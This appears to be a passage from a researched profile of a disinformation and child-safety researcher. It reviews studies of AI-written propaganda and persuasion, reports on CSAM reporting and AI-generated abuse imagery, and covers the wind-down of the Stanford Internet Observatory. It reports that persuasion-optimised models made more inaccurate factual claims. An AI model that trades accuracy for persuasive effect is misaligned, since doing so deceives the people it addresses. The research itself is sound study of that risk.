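Goldstein and colleagues thought their estimates might be a lower bound, partly because newer models would write better propaganda and a campaign could show people many articles instead of one. Later evidence on single messages only modestly supports the first reason. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,982 US adults on ten policy issues. Some read a message of 150 to 250 words by one of 24 language models, some read one by a human, and a control group read nothing.

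A model of average size moved attitudes by 5.77 points, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. The best models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models' advantage seemed to come mainly from writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Two of GPT-3's propaganda articles had gone off topic, and removing them by hand improved the result by only about two points. A propagandist using a newer model would not have to remove such articles, but a single article may not be much more persuasive.

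The 5.77 points are not directly comparable to GPT-3's 19.1, because the first figure is an average movement along an attitude scale and the second is a change in the share of people who agree. The figures also concern different issues.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but those claims were also less likely to be true. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

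Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. This eases one of the concerns in the 2021 report, although Bosselut, Grossman and Newman were writing about how cheap tailoring would become. Tailoring may also still help a fake account fit into a community.

In these experiments, people retained between 36 and 42 percent of the initial change in their views a month after talking with GPT-4o. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in text conversations about political issues. AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9,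 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. This is the best reply so far to Stafford's objection, but it only partly applies to the propaganda experiment. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas Goldstein and colleagues had people read a short article. An effect of 1.9 points is also small, although Tomz has pointed out that small effects can matter in close elections.

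Stafford had also asked whether people would act on what they said. In another part of the 2026 study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers, but neither detectably affected a new donation decision about four and a half months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 UK adults, found that conversations with AI also led people to do things such as sign real petitions. So AI can change what people do, at least straight away. But these participants had agreed to have a conversation for a study, and a covert campaign would have to find people willing to do that unpaid.

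### Finding the accounts behind the text

Grossman presented the experiment in April 2023 at *Can AI Write Persuasive Propaganda?*, a Stanford Cyber Policy Center seminar that Stamos moderated. Washington Monthly reported that, when asked about tools for detecting AI-written propaganda, she said a student's essay might be easier to catch, but that when sophisticated actors use AI, "there's no good way to detect it".

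Some propagandists have since made their use of AI easy to detect. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, examined 2,646 French articles from 84 websites tied to a pro-Russian campaign. On 50 of the sites they found traces of a model's instructions or other slips. One published article included a ten-point checklist, generated by the model, confirming that the text condemned President Macron and was positive about Putin. Apparently nobody had read the article before it went online, so this campaign did not always use the careful human editing that Goldstein and colleagues simulated. Icard and colleagues found the slips with another language model, an approach much like the one hoped for in the 2021 report, but operators who proofread would leave fewer slips to find.

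Goldstein and colleagues recommended more research on detecting what a campaign needs to reach its audience, such as fake social media accounts, rather than relying on recognising AI-written text. This works whether a person or a machine wrote the posts. They also expected propagandists to spend the money they saved on writing on better accounts and websites that hide their links to a state. SIO had already used this kind of detection on the Libyan Facebook Pages.

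Stafford's review reaches a similar conclusion. Stafford questions whether the effort of writing ever held propaganda back, and expects more harm from false identities and communities than from persuasive text. The GRU had plenty of articles in Syria but got hardly any response on Facebook, which supports this view.

Grossman and her co-authors also called for research on labels that tell readers when AI has written something. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a test of such labels. Nearly 95 percent of the participants who saw a label naming AI or a human as the author believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much the messages changed participants' views or on whether they intended to share them. Labels may be worth having for honesty's sake, but they seem to offer little defence against propaganda, and covert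 propagandists are unlikely to add them voluntarily.

In a September 2024 policy brief, *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Grossman and her four co-authors urged policymakers, platforms and civil society groups to recognise that language models can produce persuasive propaganda at much lower cost. They proposed no specific law and mostly called for research on newer models, interactive dialogue, audio, and how AI compares with expert human writers. Hackenburg and colleagues have since tested dialogue and expert persuaders, though only in text.

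## Child-safety research, the observatory's wind-down and the move to Arizona State

Grossman's research began to move from propaganda towards online safety in 2021, with the study of how search engines handle searches about suicide. Her largest study in the field was SIO's April 2024 report on the CyberTipline, the system through which American companies report child sexual abuse material (CSAM). She was the first of its nine authors.

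### From the platform to the police

US law requires online platforms to report any CSAM they find, though it does not require them to look for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline. NCMEC's staff try to locate the people who sent and received the material, and sometimes the child, then pass the report to the police. The vast majority of reports go abroad, because the big platforms are American but have many foreign users. Within the US, most go to one of 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which may investigate a report, close it or hand it to a local police department.

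Grossman discussed the study with Alex Stamos and the Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek on the podcast Moderated Content, in the episode *Stanford Internet Observatory’s CyberTipline Report*. Douek said the CyberTipline received about 36 million reports in 2023, nearly all from online platforms. Meta sent 82 percent of the platforms' reports, and Google sent the second most, at 4 percent. Telegram did not take part.

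For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and seven colleagues spent nine months interviewing 66 people at platforms, police forces, NCMEC and civil society groups. They also spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters. Interviewees valued the CyberTipline, which leads to rescues and arrests, but many thought it should work better.

It was already known in the field that the police had more reports than they could handle. In *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah (2024) added that officers could not tell which ones were urgent. They give the example of a detective who receives two reports, each about a person who posted a single image. Both images are decades old, and the children in them are now adults. Most reports like these lead nowhere, but occasionally the uploader is abusing a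 child and has slipped up once, and the detective cannot tell from the reports which kind each one is.

Part of the trouble starts with the platforms, because many of their reports lack basic information, such as the IP address used to upload the file. Most fields on the form are optional, and small companies often do not know which ones the police need. Some companies have not assigned enough engineers to the job.

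NCMEC could fill some of the gaps itself, but its technology was out of date. It had commissioned a tool to check whether an IP address in a report was also active on file-sharing networks known for CSAM, which might have helped distinguish between the detective's two reports. NCMEC had still not connected the tool a couple of years after it was finished. Technology companies pay better and often hire its engineers away. Legal restrictions on cloud services also kept NCMEC from using newer machine-learning tools, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, though interviewees disagreed about whether such sensitive data belongs in the cloud.

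The courts had added to the difficulty in 2016, when a federal appeals court held that NCMEC counts as part of the government or its agent. If NCMEC told platforms what to search for, a judge might treat their searches as warrantless government searches and exclude the evidence, so NCMEC is reluctant to put advice on good reporting in writing. In 2021 another appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless somebody at the platform has already viewed it. Often nobody has, because platforms find many files by automatically matching them to known images, partly so that their staff don't have to look at them. An officer may therefore have to get a warrant to open a file that turns out to be a familiar meme someone shared as a bad joke.

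Platforms have to report memes that meet the legal definition of CSAM, but they also report material that officers think obviously shows adults. Grossman explained that a company risks a fine if it fails to report an image that a jury later decides was CSAM, and many fines if the image went viral. Stamos added that there is no penalty for reporting too much. Officers were especially frustrated that a platform kept reporting one meme they generally considered legal. Some local police departments had stopped working with the task forces, partly because they feared liability for investigating a report too slowly.

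Interviews are a good way to learn about such incentives, but they cannot show how often police miss an urgent report. The researchers recommended that NCMEC and the task forces work with outsiders to study how reports relate to arrests and victim identification.

### What Congress and the industry did

The main recommendation was to rebuild NCMEC's technology, with more money from Congress. Grossman advised platforms to state who was involved, what the file was, where the upload came from and when it happened, including the time zone. The researchers wanted another organisation to publish these instructions because NCMEC cannot safely issue them. They also asked the Supreme Court to settle when officers need a warrant. They wanted Congress to make platforms keep reported material for longer than 90 days, because platforms had often deleted it by the time the police asked for it.

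Congress passed the REPORT Act a week after the study came out, and it became law in May 2024. It requires platforms to keep reported material for a year, lets them keep it longer to fight child exploitation, and eases some of the liability fears that had stopped cloud companies from working with NCMEC. In July the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, opened a free resource hub that included a guide to CyberTipline reporting.

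Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, listed these changes 100 days after publication but acknowledged that most had already been under way for some time. That must be true of the REPORT Act, given the dates. More money for NCMEC was still uncertain. A Senate committee had proposed an extra $4 million for the relevant grant programme, but the House version of the budget left funding unchanged. Pfefferkorn also still wanted platforms to commit engineers and staff to improving their reports.

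### The end of SIO's election work

On the podcast, Douek compared the limits on cooperation between NCMEC and the platforms with *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case then before the Supreme Court in which Missouri and Louisiana accused the Biden administration of colluding with platforms to suppress conservative speech. The states had also sued SIO and other research groups, but those groups were no longer part of the case.

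SIO had attracted this attention through the Election Integrity Partnership, a project with the University of Washington that tracked false and misleading claims about the 2020 and 2022 elections. In November 2023 the Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the government of working with universities to censor Americans. According to Fox News, the report described the partnership as a group of academics who worked to "monitor and censor Americans' online speech". CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency whose officials had dealt with the partnership, told Fox that it had never censored speech or helped anyone else do so.

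Renée DiResta, SIO's research manager, gave a different account in The Salt Lake Tribune's *I study disinformation. This election will be grim* (2024), an essay that first appeared in The New York Times. Student analysts looked for posts that might mislead people about voting or that tried to delegitimise the result. If a post was spreading and seemed to break a platform's rules, they sometimes told the company. Critics claimed the project had pushed platforms to censor 22 million tweets, but DiResta wrote that this number came from the researchers' count of viral election rumours, published after the election.

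DiResta also wrote that a clearinghouse including state and local election officials sometimes sent the analysts posts that concerned them. Officials therefore had a route to the platforms through the researchers, which gives the critics' complaint some basis. But the platforms could ignore these tips, so they were not being forced to censor. By DiResta's account, they usually did nothing, and when they acted, they mostly added a label or a fact check. Although she was defending her own work, the critics' best-known number did not measure censorship.

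Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that conservative groups had filed three lawsuits against SIO and its researchers. The House committee also subpoenaed documents, and its requests extended to students. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Destruction of a Research Group at Stanford Marks a Dangerous Partisan* (2024) quotes a Washington Post report that two continuing lawsuits and two congressional inquiries had cost Stanford millions of dollars.

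Stamos left as director in November 2023. In June 2024 Platformer reported that Stanford had not renewed DiResta's contract, that another employee's contract had expired and that others on the eight-person team had been told to look for other jobs. The Washington Post's *Stanford's top disinformation research group collapses under pressure* reported that only three staff remained and that they would either leave or move to Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. Jim Jordan, the Republican who chaired the House committee, celebrated with a post that began "Free speech wins again!"

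In a statement that Tech Policy Press' *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research* dates to June 17, Stanford denied that it had dismantled the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO) because of outside pressure. It acknowledged that SIO had a funding problem because its founding grants would soon run out. Stanford said Jeff Hancock, a communication professor, would lead SIO, and that the child-safety work, journal, annual conference and teaching consortium would continue. DiResta wrote that Stanford was "refocusing" SIO and had ended its rapid-response work on elections.

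Political pressure could have been a cause even if Stanford is right that the money was running out. Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* (2024), an NPR story, cites the Post's reporting that SIO had struggled to raise funds in an increasingly hostile climate. The SIO name stayed in use for at least a few months, as Stanford's *Trust and Safety Research Conference 2024 Agenda* (2024) lists Hancock as SIO's faculty director that September. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center hosted the conference a year later, according to its *4th Annual Trust and Safety Research Conference* (2025).

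Grossman was a research scholar at SIO at the end of April 2024, when she wrote about the CyberTipline for Lawfare. Her biography in the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism's *About the Howard Center* lists research scholar posts at both SIO and the Cyber Policy Center before she joined Arizona State in 2025, but gives no date for her move between the two posts.

### Schools, platforms and AI-made images

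In May 2025 Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu published a report on CSAM made or altered with generative AI. They were particularly interested in nudify apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image. Since 2023 the press had reported on boys in several states using such apps on photographs of girls at their schools.

The researchers interviewed 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025, read documents from four public school districts and coded state legislation. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* summarises the results. Schools generally did not discuss nudify apps with students, and some had handled incidents badly.

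*Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) reports that teachers generally had no training for such an incident. Some schools were slow to act on a tip, failed to tell the authorities in time, or concentrated on discipline and neglected the victims. The law was part of the problem. Most states require school staff to report suspected sexual abuse, but it was often unclear whether a fake image counts. The legal definition of abuse includes using a child to produce CSAM, and a child whose photograph somebody alters has not taken part in producing the image.

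The evidence on schools is thin despite the 52 interviews, which included eight groups that run online training for schools but only one teacher. The researchers could not get an interview with any school leader. They chose the four districts because the press had reported incidents there, so the documents show how a school's response can go wrong but not how schools usually respond. Interviewees disagreed about how common the incidents were, and the researchers said they did not know how to interpret this. It is also debatable whether schools should warn students about nudify apps, since a warning might lead some of them to try one.

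Dozens of states had passed laws on AI CSAM by mid-2025, but few of those laws addressed what to do when the offender is a child. Some legislators and aides admitted they had not really had child offenders in mind. Pfefferkorn recommends that states clarify when schools must report an incident, consider treating it as cyberbullying, and favour counselling and education over prosecution. Some interviewees disagreed and wanted criminal charges. A few states had already adopted counselling or education for young or first-time offenders.

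Platforms reported the AI CSAM they found but did not systematically try to determine whether AI had made it. The CyberTipline form has a "Generative AI" checkbox, but in practice NCMEC and the police had to work this out. This matters because investigators need to know whether there is a real child to rescue, although AI images can also involve real children. NCMEC told Grossman about people who had made AI images of children they had access to.

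Legal risk also discouraged AI companies from red teaming, or testing a model by trying to make it misbehave, because a tester who gets a model to produce CSAM may have committed a crime. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) quotes an engineer at Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, who said the nonprofit would do more testing if the law were clearer. Anthropic, however, told Mithani that its own experts test for child sexual exploitation material.

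Pfefferkorn wants Congress to protect companies that do such testing in good faith. One objection is that offenders could pose as safety staff, so she suggests covering only a company's employees and contractors. She has also met political resistance from people who see the idea as a favour to big technology companies. In September 2025 there was still no federal protection. Arkansas had exempted testing from its own law, but a state cannot protect anyone from federal charges.

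Britain has moved further, with a government measure to let designated bodies test AI models. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes CSAM, welcomes the measure in *Harm without limits* (2026) and hopes to be one of those bodies. When the IWF published the report in early 2026, Parliament was also close to making it a crime to possess or supply an AI tool designed to generate CSAM. The EU was negotiating a similar ban. The US had no federal law specifically against such tools, and a district court had ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI CSAM, though not its production.

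### Has the flood arrived?

When the CyberTipline study came out in 2024, much of the press coverage was about AI. According to NCJA, a criminal justice association, Grossman told The New York Times that highly realistic AI material would flood the CyberTipline "almost certainly in the years to come", making it harder to find real children. Stamos predicted that AI-generated CSAM would be the norm in five years, and he wanted Congress, NCMEC and the platforms to modernise the reporting system together before then.

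They worried because of how the system handles its present volume. Most reports concern the same few hundred thousand images, which software can recognise. On the first day that NCMEC received a million reports, nearly all contained slightly different versions of one meme, so the staff could write code to group them, but they still needed a couple of weeks to catch up. That method would not have worked on a million different AI-generated images.

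A year later, frontline platform staff told Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Liu that they believed AI CSAM was still rare on their platforms. Their impression counts against a flood of it by early 2025, but the platforms were not checking systematically, and realistic AI images are hard to spot. IWF analysts can often identify them only because they know the victim and know the scene never happened.

In 2025, IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. It found 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. The percentage increase is so large because the 2024 count was so small, and IWF says AI material is still a relatively small share of the CSAM it deals with.

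These figures cannot show whether the CyberTipline is flooded, because IWF counts images and videos that its analysts have assessed, while the CyberTipline counts reports, most of which come from platforms. A count of CyberTipline reports labeled as involving AI would be unreliable because platforms were not applying those labels systematically. Grossman was right that realistic AI material would increase quickly, but IWF's evidence does not yet support the stronger claim that it would overwhelm the police. She gave no date, and the five-year period Stamos gave runs until 2029.

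### Arizona State

Grossman now works at the Howard Center, which is part of Arizona State's journalism school. Students at the centre work on investigations that professional news organisations publish. The centre lists her main research interests as AI, trust and safety, online child safety and political disinformation.

Her journalism there has also covered the cosmic radiation that pilots and flight attendants receive at high altitude. *Scientists call on FAA to regulate cosmic radiation exposure for flight crews* (2026), which she wrote with Patrick Terpstra of Scripps News, reports that a National Academies study ordered by Congress found that this radiation should be considered an occupational hazard. The story followed Cronkite News' *Exposed* (2026), a joint investigation by the Howard Center and Scripps News, which found that the Federal Aviation Administration did almost nothing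 to protect crews.
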